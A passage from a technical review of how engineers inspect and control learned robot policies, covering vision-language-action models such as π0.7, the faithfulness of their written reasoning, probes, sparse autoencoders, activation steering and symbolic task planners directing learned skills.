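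In simulation, the team also varied how much data the general policy had seen before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on only 15 percent of a new task's demonstrations, every increase in the earlier data improved its average progress. Sutton's argument would predict this trend, but full successes on these tasks were too rare to show it, so the team measured partial progress. The team was also testing its own policy, and although blind trials prevent an operator from favouring it, the team still chose the tasks.

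After π0, Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025, which controls a mobile robot that cleans up. π*0.6 followed in November 2025 and also learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. The company released π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters, in April 2026. Ai and colleagues report that a single π0.7 model, without further training for each task, matched specialist versions of π*0.6 at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It completed more boxes per hour than the specialist, and more items from a varied pile of laundry.

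Much of the improvement came from data that developers used to discard. Ai and colleagues included failed attempts and recordings of earlier models, and labelled each recording with its speed, quality and any mistakes. When they left out either the labels or the recordings of earlier models, performance fell on all the tasks they compared. π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a large two-armed industrial robot for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, about as often as experienced operators did when they first tried to fold shirts by remote control on that robot.

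These are the developer's own results. An outside test of the older π0 was less favorable, although it came from a competitor. In *BagelVLA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained π0 and their own model on the same demonstrations. π0 averaged 65 percent success over basic tasks on a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 95 percent of trials at picking and placing familiar objects, 55 percent with unfamiliar objects, and 35 percent at pouring fries. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T models belong to the same class of general policy.

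Learned policies can do things for which nobody has written a convincing symbolic program, such as folding a shirt from an arbitrary heap. They are not yet reliable enough for a production line.

### Why a learned policy resists inspection

Suppose a technician wants to know how hard the robot will press during the peg search. In the behaviour tree, the maximum force is one number in a known position. In π0, a learned policy, the force results from calculations involving billions of parameters, most of which also contribute to other movements. No single parameter stands for the maximum force, so the technician can't look it up. Researchers can look for it in the network's internal activity, but that requires additional models and experiments.

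The policy's output has no marked steps either. On a robot that runs at 50 actions per second, π0.7 computes a new chunk after every 15 or 25 actions (0.3 or 0.5 seconds). These intervals are fixed in advance and don't depend on when the robot stops searching and starts inserting. A technician who wants the robot to pause before inserting the pin has nowhere in the program to add the pause. She can mark the moment in a recording, but her mark doesn't affect the next run.

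The policy's movements are also harder to predict. Because the policy starts from random noise, it can move differently in the same scene. An engineer can make a run repeatable by reusing the same random numbers, but she still has to run the policy to find out what it will do, and a slightly different camera image may change the result.

Correcting one aspect of the behaviour usually means collecting new examples and retraining. Retraining changes weights that the rest of the behaviour depends on, and can worsen performance even on the task the examples show. In one of the TRI LBM Team's simulated tasks, the robot had to turn a cup upside down. After fine-tuning on this task, the general policy succeeded in only 33.5 percent of trials, considerably less than before. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. This freezing disappeared when the team made the test conditions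 less familiar. In another task, stacking plates, the fine-tuned policy did worse than the specialist policy under unfamiliar conditions, and inspecting its behaviour revealed no systematic cause.

Stopping the robot depends less on the weights, because a conventional controller between the policy and the motors can limit speed and force whatever the network outputs. But these limits are the same everywhere, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "press gently until the pin is in the hole" unless another program detects when the pin is in the hole, which reintroduces a predicate.

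### Language as the control interface

Supporters of learned policies reply that people can talk to the robot instead of reading its weights. A new colleague can follow instructions and accept corrections without anyone inspecting their neurons. Using ordinary language also spares the technician from learning a formal notation.

π0.7 goes furthest in this direction. Its prompt contains the overall task, such as "peel vegetables", and a subtask, such as "pick up the peeler". It can also contain the labels from training. The developers always request the highest quality score and "mistake: false", and they ask for a speed that only the fastest 15 percent or so of the recordings reached. They can strengthen the effect by computing the action both with and without these labels and moving it further in the direction of the difference.

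The subtask can come from a second model or from a person, and it can change while the robot works. A person coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not learned, by giving one spoken instruction after another. The developers can then train the second model on a record of the coaching to give similar instructions, so that the robot does the task without a person's help. This addresses the complaint about retraining, since nobody has to demonstrate the movements. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model.

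A separate image model can add to the words a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. This helped with unusual requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". A supervisor could in principle look at the picture to see what the robot is about to try to do.

All these inputs make some movements more likely than others. When the technician in the block task forbids on(small, middle), the planner cannot return a plan that breaks her rule. A learned policy given the same rule in words will comply only to the extent that its training has linked those words to suitable movements. A person who sets "Mistake: false" is likewise requesting behaviour that resembles the recordings without mistakes. Language is a convenient way to correct a robot, but people have to watch the robot to find out whether the correction worked.

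### Policies that write before they act

Before each movement, some policies also generate text, either the next subtask or a longer chain of reasoning about the scene, and use it as an additional input for generating the action. This appears to restore what the symbolic program offered, because a person could read what the robot is about to do and change the text if it is wrong.

Hu and colleagues' model, BagelVLA, works in three stages. Given an instruction to stack coloured cubes in a certain order, it first writes the next subtask, then predicts an image of the scene after that subtask, and finally generates the movement from the instruction, the written subtask and the predicted image. On a real robot, it completed 73.3 percent of the stacking trials. In a second task, which involved solving a sum and laying out the equation in blocks, it completed 63.3 percent. Versions without the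 written subtask completed 43.3 and 33.3 percent.

Hu and colleagues also report a "planning accuracy" of 95 percent for stacking and 85 percent for sums, about 22 percentage points above the success rate in each task. This measure records whether the robot moved in the right direction from 20 intermediate states, and does not score the written text. They attribute the gap mainly to imprecise fine movements, so a robot can be on its way to the right cube and still fail to stack it. The results also show that a model with written subtasks performs better, but they do not show that the robot would follow a subtask if someone changed it.

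The predicted image is less informative for a supervisor than it seems, because BagelVLA normally doesn't finish generating it. To save time, the model performs only the first generation step and uses the internal result to choose the action. In a test with a simulated robot, finishing the image first raised the computing time per chunk from 1.23 to 6.04 seconds and made the robot less successful.

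### Whether the text determines the motion

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. Under its strict definition of faithfulness, the observation may affect the action only through the reasoning text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no other way to restore the original decision.

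Manipulation can hardly meet this condition. A network given only the words "insert the pin" could not locate the hole to within a millimetre, so it also needs the image. But with the image and the original instruction, it may be able to choose the movement without the text. Whether it does so has to be tested experimentally.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the short reasoning text that DeepThinkVLA, a manipulation model, writes before every ten actions. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each kind of text.

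| Text given to the model | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| its own reasoning | 86% |
| correct reasoning | 89% |
| its own reasoning with actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| gibberish | 90% |
| no text | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and 100 episodes are too few to rule out an effect of several percentage points. Still, if the robot had carried out the reversed instructions, it would have failed constantly.

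Karnik and colleagues then compared the model's own text with the gripper's movement. When the text included a plan to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 percent, and stayed within 2 millimetres of its position in the rest. Some of the inactivity may be harmless, because the model can generate text about a grasp while the arm is still approaching the object, but the opposite movements are harder to excuse. When the plan was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

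Correcting the model's reasoning text did not raise the robot's success rate either. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to detect when the text was going wrong and steer it towards a correct version. According to an AI judge, this raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3 to 90.2 percent. Over 1,509 episodes, however, the success rate went from 78.9 to 78.3 percent. The changed text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so it did affect the robot's movements, but it did not reliably make them match what the text described.

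An experiment with the same model shows that the reasoning it writes can strongly affect whether it succeeds. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the image alone did not reveal which task to do. The model succeeded in 97.3 percent of episodes with the correct instruction, but in only 11.5 percent when the instruction named the wrong object and the model reasoned from it. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the correct one, success rose to 59.3 percent, and all ten tasks improved.

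These results are compatible. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was always correct, so the model could find the goal without its own reasoning. In Trinh and colleagues' repair, the reasoning was the only input that named the right object. DeepThinkVLA's text can therefore redirect the robot from one object to another, but it is a poor guide to when the gripper will open or close, so a supervisor can't safely rely on the text "release the pot" to know when the pot will drop. The redirection was also incomplete. The repaired runs stayed 38 percentage points below the runs with a correct instruction, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

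Other models depend more on their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the Embodied Chain-of-Thought policy, in which rewriting the reasoning based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 percent. Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. In one scene, its reasoning relied on a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and the arrow for that lane was yellow. With corrected reasoning, the car slowed to a stop. Steering the reasoning in the same way as for DeepThinkVLA reduced the collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 percent in 300 difficult simulated scenes, though the reduction over all 888 scenes was not significant.

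Even in driving, a model's written reasoning is only loosely connected to the path it predicts. Foutter and colleagues tested an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often predicted a better path even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. Training that rewards only the path does nothing to reward accurate text.

Developers can tie a model's written reasoning more closely to its movements. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether each part of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the final movement, and used its scores as a reward. The resulting model responded 1.6 times as well as an existing one to rare situations that they had created by editing images. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still not use the reasoning to choose its movements. *Do What You Say* (2025)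 addresses the mismatch while the robot is running. Its method keeps the written plan fixed, has the policy propose several movements, and selects one whose predicted outcome fits the plan. The text then constrains the robot, but only as well as the system can predict each movement's outcome and judge whether it matches the plan.

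## Reading and steering a learned policy from the inside

A policy's written reasoning may not match its movements, but engineers can examine the network itself. Some researchers think this could make a separate symbolic layer unnecessary, because the policy already contains human concepts. A vision-language-action model is first trained on internet data that includes words such as "slow", "cup" and "above". If the model still represents these concepts after training on robot data, people could read and adjust them inside the network without writing any predicates or operators.

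Whether this gives people control depends on what they can do with a concept. A concept is decodable if a program can recover it from the network's activity. It is causal if changing it inside the network changes what the robot does. It is usable if a person can adjust it to get the change she intends whenever she needs it, without disturbing the rest of the robot's behaviour. A car's warm exhaust pipe is like a concept that is decodable but not causal, because it is a good sign that the engine is running, but cooling it will not stop the engine. Pinching the fuel line is causal but not usable, because it slows the car but is not a practical way to control its speed.

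### Reading symbolic facts with probes

Each layer of the network produces a vector for every image patch and every piece of the instruction. In OpenVLA, each vector has 4,096 numbers. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), superposition prevents any single number from having a nameable meaning. The network represents more concepts than a vector has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore look for a concept in a direction, a particular combination of many numbers.

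A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such a combination. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on all 33 sets of vectors that OpenVLA's language model produces. For an activity vector *h*, a probe computes

*ŷ* = *σ*(*Wh* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *W* and the offsets *b*, and the function *σ* maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Each number in *ŷ* is the estimated probability that one symbolic statement, such as on(bowl, plate) or grasped(bowl), is true.

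The policy ran ten simulated tasks in which the arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. Hand-written detectors supplied the correct answers for training the probes. The probes were more than 90 percent accurate in most layers on held-out episodes. Lu and colleagues then sent the statements produced by the probes to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system, while the robot worked. DIARC can use them to detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. An operator sees the statements next to the camera image and can review them after the run.

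Lu and colleagues warn that the test was easy. Apart from the two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination was always the plate. Accuracy is also a lenient measure. A probe that always outputs "false" is 95 percent accurate on a statement that is true 5 percent of the time, and the team kept every statement that was true in 1 to 99 percent of frames. They also recorded only successful episodes, but an operator most needs to know the state of the task when something is going wrong.

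Probes don't solve the vocabulary problem either, since someone has to choose each predicate and write a detector for it. And a probe shows only that a fact can be decoded from the policy's internal activity. It could decode on(bowl, plate) even if nothing the robot does depends on that fact.

### Finding concepts nobody chose

Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of predicates. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activity vector *x* as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder produces a code *f*(*x*) with one number per direction, almost all of them zero. Its decoder adds up the directions in these proportions to get a reconstruction *x̂*. Training typically reduces

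‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*(*x*)|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises codes that use many directions. A larger *λ* leaves fewer directions active. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a variant that keeps only the 64 largest of 2,048 numbers. The paper uses the resulting features to look for patterns of behaviour associated with success or failure.

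People still have to work out what each feature represents. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models. They compared how active each feature was in tasks with and without a given concept, and gave more weight to features that were active often. They found features for 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space.

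Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a second model applies here, because the autoencoder only approximates the activity. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 positions that represent its upcoming actions and encoded the average. The reconstruction captured more than 95 percent of the variation, so by that measure it looked nearly complete. But when they put it back into the running policy, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Encoding each position separately avoided the problem in π0.5.

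### Labelling parts of the network with words

Robot data is scarce, and sparse autoencoders need a lot of it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a method that requires no additional data. It examines the feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

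FFN(*x*) = Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *wᵢ*

The vectors *wᵢ* are fixed once training ends, but the weights *fᵢ*(*x*) depend on the input, so a camera image and an instruction determine how much of each vector the layer adds.

A language model's last step turns a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues applied this step directly to the fixed vectors and labelled each one with its highest-scoring tokens. One vector in π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "toughness". Another promotes Spanish first names such as "javier" and "jorge", which are unlikely to be useful for controlling a robot arm.

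They sampled ten vectors from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is built on, and counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Meaningful vectors were about as common after robot training as before. Training had turned fewer than a quarter of the neurons (each a weight together with its vector) over to action prediction, and many of the others still corresponded to clear concepts. But 4 tokens out of 30 is a low threshold. The labels also describe which words a vector would promote, while these policies output only actions. The only way to find out whether a vector labelled "slow" has anything to do with slow movement is to change it.

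### Steering by fixing the weights

Activation steering changes a network's internal activity while it runs in order to change its behaviour. Häon and colleagues choose a set *S* of vectors with similar labels and fix their weights at a constant *α*:

*f̃ᵢ*(*x*) = *α* if *i* is in *S*, and *fᵢ*(*x*) otherwise

The layer's output then changes by the sum of (*α* − *fᵢ*(*x*)) *wᵢ* over the chosen vectors. If an engineer fixes the weight of a "slow" vector at 10 when it would have been 0.5, the layer adds 9.5 more of that vector. Later layers process the altered output as usual, and nobody has to retrain the model.

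In simulation, the team steered OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten runs per task in each configuration. "Fast" clusters of 10 or 20 vectors moved the arm 27.73 percent further on average than "slow" clusters. The difference was statistically significant in every matched comparison, but effect sizes ranged from negligible to large. These figures don't measure whether the arm finished the task. In a separate test, "up" clusters had much more effect in the later half of the network than in the earlier half.

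The team also steered π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates its actions as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, at low, medium and high lifting heights, and of putting a toy seal on a plate, at three speeds. The instructions in the training data never mentioned height or speed, so steering had to connect the words "low" and "slow" with unlabelled differences between demonstrations.

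Each condition had ten runs. Fixing six "low" vectors at 10 produced the lowest lifts, and a cluster for "slow" and "safe" produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" clusters gave results similar to those without intervention, perhaps because the model's usual movements were already high and fast. Six randomly chosen vectors also made little difference, which suggests that the labels matter. Adding the words to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket", had less effect than steering. But this is a weak test of language because the model had never seen such instructions. π0.7, by contrast, receives speed labels throughout its training.

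In the speed experiment, the team computed the steered movements at every step but had the arm carry out only the unsteered ones, so that they could compare all conditions in the same situations. The result therefore shows that steering changes which movement the policy proposes, but not that a robot would complete the task while steering kept it slow, because each slowed movement would change the next camera image.

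Even so, the experiments provide evidence that some concepts are causal. Steering between "slow" and "fast" also worked better in one direction, and had almost no effect in the other.

### When the robot ignores a concept it has encoded

An instruction can be readable inside a network and still not determine what the robot picks up. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left a familiar scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the object from the original instruction in 80.8 percent of trials and for the requested one in 10.8 percent. With NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2 and 4.2 percent.

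Yet probes could identify the requested object from both models' activity with "essentially perfect accuracy". This is less surprising given that the probes read the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name enters the network. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the models had not lost the name, and they do not claim to have found the cause of the failure. They did find a clue, which is that π0.5's internal vectors for different instructions grouped mainly by the requested object before fine-tuning but afterwards, in the middle layers, grouped mainly by the scene.

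*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the problem more precisely. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy can succeed either by finding the named object in the image or by going to where that object stood during training. Zhang and colleagues separated the two strategies by swapping the object with another one. π0.5's attention, the mechanism that collects information from other positions in the network, still linked the object's name to the right part of the image, but the arm usually went to the old place.

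The instruction can influence π0.5's actions either directly or by affecting how the network processes the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn.

| Change to π0.5 | Episodes in which it reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| none | 29 of 200 |
| route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

The object's visual location therefore affects the arm's movements, but the direct route often overrides it and sends the arm to the familiar place. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route, so an ordinary success rate would not have revealed the conflict.

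The diagnosis also led to a repair. As described for π0, the policy generates motion by following a predicted rate of change *v*. Zhang and colleagues compute how much *v* changes when they weaken the route through the image (*v*ᵍ) and when they block the direct route (*v*ᵈ), and then use

*ṽ* = *v* + 5*v*ᵍ − *v*ᵈ

This strengthens the influence of the object's visible location and removes the direct effect of the instruction. Without retraining, success on one set of tasks with moved objects rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 using tasks and starting states that were also in the evaluation, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

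The repair works only if the policy has already located the object. For a carton of milk, it raised successful reaches from 0 to 46 out of 50. For barbecue sauce it made no difference, because π0.5's attention barely distinguished the sauce from other objects. The arm goes to the wrong place in both failures, so they look the same from the outside.

A more obvious existing method strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. When the target was alphabet soup, this reduced successful reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, because it also strengthened the policy's tendency to reach towards the soup's old place.

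### How wording reaches the action

To find out where in the network an instruction affects the motion, researchers use activation patching. They run the policy once with the original instruction and once with a corrupted one, such as "left" changed to "right". They then repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activity of one layer with the activity saved from the original run. If *M* measures the error in the predicted motion, the effect of layer *ℓ* is

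*M*(corrupted run with layer *ℓ* restored) − *M*(corrupted run)

A large drop in the error means that the layer carries information from the instruction that the motion depends on.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied this method to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions, using 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. Synonyms had little effect on either model, which is what a user would want. But naming an object that was not in the scene also had little effect, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the scene usually determines the target. Removing the instruction had a strong effect on both models, and reversing its directions had an even stronger one.

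The effect was concentrated in the early layers that process the instruction in GR00T N1.7, but spread over the earliest layers and some later ones in π0.5, so engineers could not inspect both models in the same place. A faster method estimates each layer's effect from gradients instead of rerunning the model. Its results matched those of activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

Reversing a direction in GR00T N1.7 changed the predicted motion greatly but left the overall pattern of activity much the same. A monitor that checked only for unusual activity might therefore miss a switch from left to right. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their method shows whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly. They compared predicted motions with recordings and did not run the predictions on a robot.

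### A label can be wrong

Grant and colleagues replaced activity on a larger scale. They recorded π0.5's activity during one task and overwrote part of its activity with the recording at every step of another. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, the arm moved as it had in the recorded task, even though the camera showed a different scene. The effect was much weaker in GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, at 57.0 and 52.1 percent.

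On a real UR10e arm, replaying recorded activity made the robot do the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. The robot never did this without the recording or with a random change of activity. This is strong causal influence by the standards of these experiments, and "pick up this block" would be a natural label for the recording.

Grant and colleagues then moved the block by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs the arm went to the block's old position, where it picked up whichever block was there or closed its gripper on air. The recording contained a path to fixed coordinates rather than the concept of picking up a block, but the wrong label would have predicted the robot's behaviour perfectly as long as the block stayed in place.

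### Choosing which parts to retrain

Internal analysis can also guide retraining. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) retrain only the parts of a policy that seem relevant to a new task. They use 20 demonstrations of the task to score the policy's attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that collect information from other positions. For each recorded moment, they find the moments in other demonstrations when a head's activity was most similar, and average the actions people took at those moments. The closer this average is to the action taken at the original moment, the better the head's score.

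The method selects 20 of 144 heads. Mitra and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, applied to all heads. They ran 40 trials per task on a real Franka arm.

| Task | π0, all heads | π0, selected heads | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place marker in mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| press button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| pick up cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
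| place cube in bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| push cup to bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

Selecting heads did better in nine of the ten comparisons and trained 96 percent fewer parameters. Some of the differences were only two or three trials, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The method therefore reduces the training needed to correct a policy by demonstration.

The method does less to make the policy readable. The score shows that a head's activity is related to the right action, but the method doesn't require knowing what the head represents. The correction also extends beyond the selected heads. When Mitra and colleagues retrained only those heads, the robot placed the marker in the mug in just 10 percent of trials. To reach the results in the table, they also had to retrain the feed-forward layers that follow the heads, which affect other behaviour too.

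### What a usable control requires

The constant *α* has no physical unit, unlike the force limit in a behaviour tree. An engineer can find out how much an *α* of 10 slows the arm only by trying it, and the result may not hold for the next task. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a direction can shift between models, between tasks and over time, so a vector labelled "up" may not always behave the same way. A single cluster can also mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". The researchers do not yet know how fine-tuning affects steering, which they tested only on picking and placing objects with a single arm. A factory that relied on steering would have to retest its controls after every retraining.

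Fixing a weight also pushes the network towards the same value whatever the robot is doing. Grant and colleagues describe a more selective approach by Buurmeijer and colleagues, who read a quantity from π0.5's activity and make only the smallest change needed to correct it. This changed how a real robot grasped and which object it chose. Grant and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Swann and colleagues used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer π0.5's choice of object on a real robot. The robot received no instruction in that test, so the steering did not have to override one.

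Steering adds little for speed and height, which a conventional controller can already limit. It would be more valuable for qualities that engineers cannot easily express as a limit, such as care in handling a component. But these qualities are also the hardest to measure, so it would be difficult to show that a control labelled "careful" makes the robot careful and not merely slow.

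## Symbolic plans that direct learned skills

In the most common hybrid of symbols and learning, a symbolic task model decides which step comes next, and a learned policy carries out that step as a skill. If this division holds, a technician can reorder the steps without changing any weights. Unlike activation steering, this approach does not try to control the policy by changing its internal activations.

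### Plan, execute, check, replan

Suppose a robot has a learned skill for moving a block, and has to move the two-block stack from the left place to the right. The control software repeats five steps:

1. A perception program turns the camera images into facts, such as on(small, large) and clear(middle).
2. A planner uses the PDDL operator to find a sequence of moves from these facts to the goal.
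3. The software passes the first move to the skill, which runs until its end condition holds, for example that the gripper is open and the arm has withdrawn.
4. The perception program looks again, and the software compares the new facts with the effects listed in the operator. After the first move, on(small, middle) and clear(large) should be true.
5. If they are, the robot goes on to the next move. If not, the planner makes a new plan from the new facts.

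If the skill drops the small block at the right place instead of the middle, the check fails and the planner returns a new three-move plan that starts by moving the small block from the right to the middle. The programmer doesn't have to foresee this mistake, as they would with a behaviour tree.

Checking whether each skill succeeded matters more as tasks get longer. If each skill works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, a task that needs four skills in a row succeeds only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the robot notices every failure and can retry once, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole task 96 percent. The 96 percent figure assumes that the checks are perfect and that a failure never prevents a retry.

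### Why a valid plan may have no motion

The operator for moving a block doesn't mention grasps or paths. Suppose three blocks stand in a row, 1 centimetre apart, and the gripper's fingers are 2 centimetres thick. Nothing is on top of the middle block, so a plan that moves it first is valid, but the fingers don't fit between the blocks.

Task and motion planning searches for the steps and the movements together. For a plan with actions *a*₁, …, *aₙ*, the software must find values *θ*₁, …, *θₙ* that specify a grasp, a placement and a path for each action. The arm must be able to reach every position without a collision, and each action must start from where the previous one ended. Because of this last requirement, a choice made in one step can affect a much later one. A robot that grasps a mug from above can lift it off a table, but may not be able to put it on a low shelf because its hand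 is in the way. The software then has to go back and choose a different grasp.

Some planners fix the symbolic plan first, search for suitable values, and try another plan if they find none. Since the values are continuous, a failed search usually doesn't prove that no motion exists, so the software has to stop after a time limit. Other planners turn the reason for the failure into a new fact, for example that the left block obstructs the central one, so the symbolic planner moves the left block first. Lang2Manip similarly reports to the language model that it could not find suitable joint angles.

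Learned skills make this check harder. A conventional motion planner computes the whole path before the arm moves, so it can reject an impossible step in advance. A policy like π0.5 generates its path about a second at a time and needs new camera images to continue. The robot often has to try the skill to find out whether it works, so the check afterwards matters more.

### A pointer through a list of steps

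*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a symbolic plan to direct its backbone, a small vision-language-action model called VLA-Adapter. A fixed grammar with no learned parts splits the instruction into steps, using seven operations: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. An instruction to put the black bowl in the bottom drawer and close it becomes three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. The backbone receives the full instruction followed by the current step, and generates eight actions at a time.

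A pointer marks the current step. Before each new chunk of actions, it moves forward by one step if

*d* ≥ 2, *Γ* = 1 and *p* > 0.5

Here *d* counts the chunks since the pointer last moved, and *p* is a small trained classifier's estimate that the step is finished. *Γ* is a rule about the gripper. For pick, *Γ* is 1 if the gripper's last command was to close and its fingers are still apart, which suggests something is between them. For place, turn on and turn off, it is 1 if the robot held something during the step and then opened the gripper. For open, close and push, it is always 1. Zhu and colleagues call the rule a precondition gate, although it tests whether the current step looks finished, not whether the next one can begin.

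The gripper rule doesn't use the camera, so a bad image cannot affect it. But it also cannot tell a bowl from a mug, or a bowl released over the drawer from one released beside it, so only the classifier could detect these errors.

On a real myCobot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the plain backbone in 40. NS-VLA led by 20 percentage points in each of three task groups: picking (22 successes against 16, in 30 trials each), moving (18 against 12, in 30), and placing (20 against 12, in 40). If the pointer were responsible, the lead should be larger for placing, which takes two steps, than for picking, which takes one. On a one-step plan, the backbone receives only the original instruction and the pointer has no second step to move to, so the lead at picking must come from differences in training or from chance.

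Zhu and colleagues found similar evidence in simulation, where they removed one component at a time and ran 500 episodes of long tasks from LIBERO.

| Version of NS-VLA | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| complete | 40.6% |
| without the gripper rule | 39.0% |
| without the plan and pointer while the robot works | 38.0% |
| without practice in simulation | 28.2% |

The plan and pointer together added 2.6 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 8.0, so they may have made no difference. Practice, in which the policy attempts the tasks and learns from its successes, added 12.4 points.

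The plan is also used in training. Software splits each demonstration into steps wherever the gripper closes or opens, and half of the training examples include the current step. When Zhu and colleagues left the steps out of training as well, success fell to zero, but that figure comes from a single training run that collapsed. Two other runs of the plain backbone scored 42.5 and 45.5 percent on 200 long episodes, compared with 42.0 percent for NS-VLA in the main comparison. Labelled steps may make such collapses less likely, but three runs are too few to tell.

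Better evidence for NS-VLA comes from 2,519 altered versions of the long tasks, with changes to things such as lighting, camera position or wording. NS-VLA solved 47.1 percent of them, while a backbone run that had not collapsed solved 31.2 percent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the plan from that of the extra practice.

The gripper rule improved the pointer's accuracy much more than the robot's success. With the rule, 68.2 percent of the pointer's moves came after the step was complete or at most three chunks before, compared with only 23.2 percent without it. A supervisor who watches the pointer can therefore track progress far more accurately, though nearly a third of its moves still come too early.

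### A task graph with a memory

The pointer in NS-VLA can only stay or advance. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design closer to the full loop, which uses a task graph instead of a list. Each node contains an instruction, its current status, and the conditions for starting, success and failure. The graph can branch, so the next step can depend on what the cameras show.

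A node also specifies who should carry it out. In one example, the robot exposes a marked board, a person sprays it, and the robot wipes it. The wiping step becomes available when the cameras detect that the person has sprayed the board. The system records each decision and observed change in a memory that it only adds to. This helps when a camera image doesn't show what has already happened, since a wiped board may look the same as an untouched one.

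Chavan and colleagues' first experiment tested how the graph can indicate where the policy should act. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 231 demonstrations of a seven-step procedure for handling surgical instruments, and trained one version to use a magenta ring drawn on the camera image. With the ring, this version succeeded in all 25 trials. Without it, the policy succeeded in 20 of 25, and in all five failures it put an instrument in the wrong container. They have not yet tested whether the graph keeps steps in order, whether the checks work, or whether the robot recovers from failures.

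The instruction referred only to the "highlighted" destination, so removing the ring removed the information about which container to use. Without it, the robot chose correctly in 5 of 10 trials in the two ambiguous steps, as expected from guessing. Chavan and colleagues trained another version by rewarding attention to the relevant part of the image. That version received the words "left" or "right" instead of a ring and also succeeded in all 25 trials.

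A ring could still be a convenient control because a person can see and move it. Chavan and colleagues caution that they have not shown the robot would follow a ring to a place absent from the demonstrations.

### A formula as an input to the network

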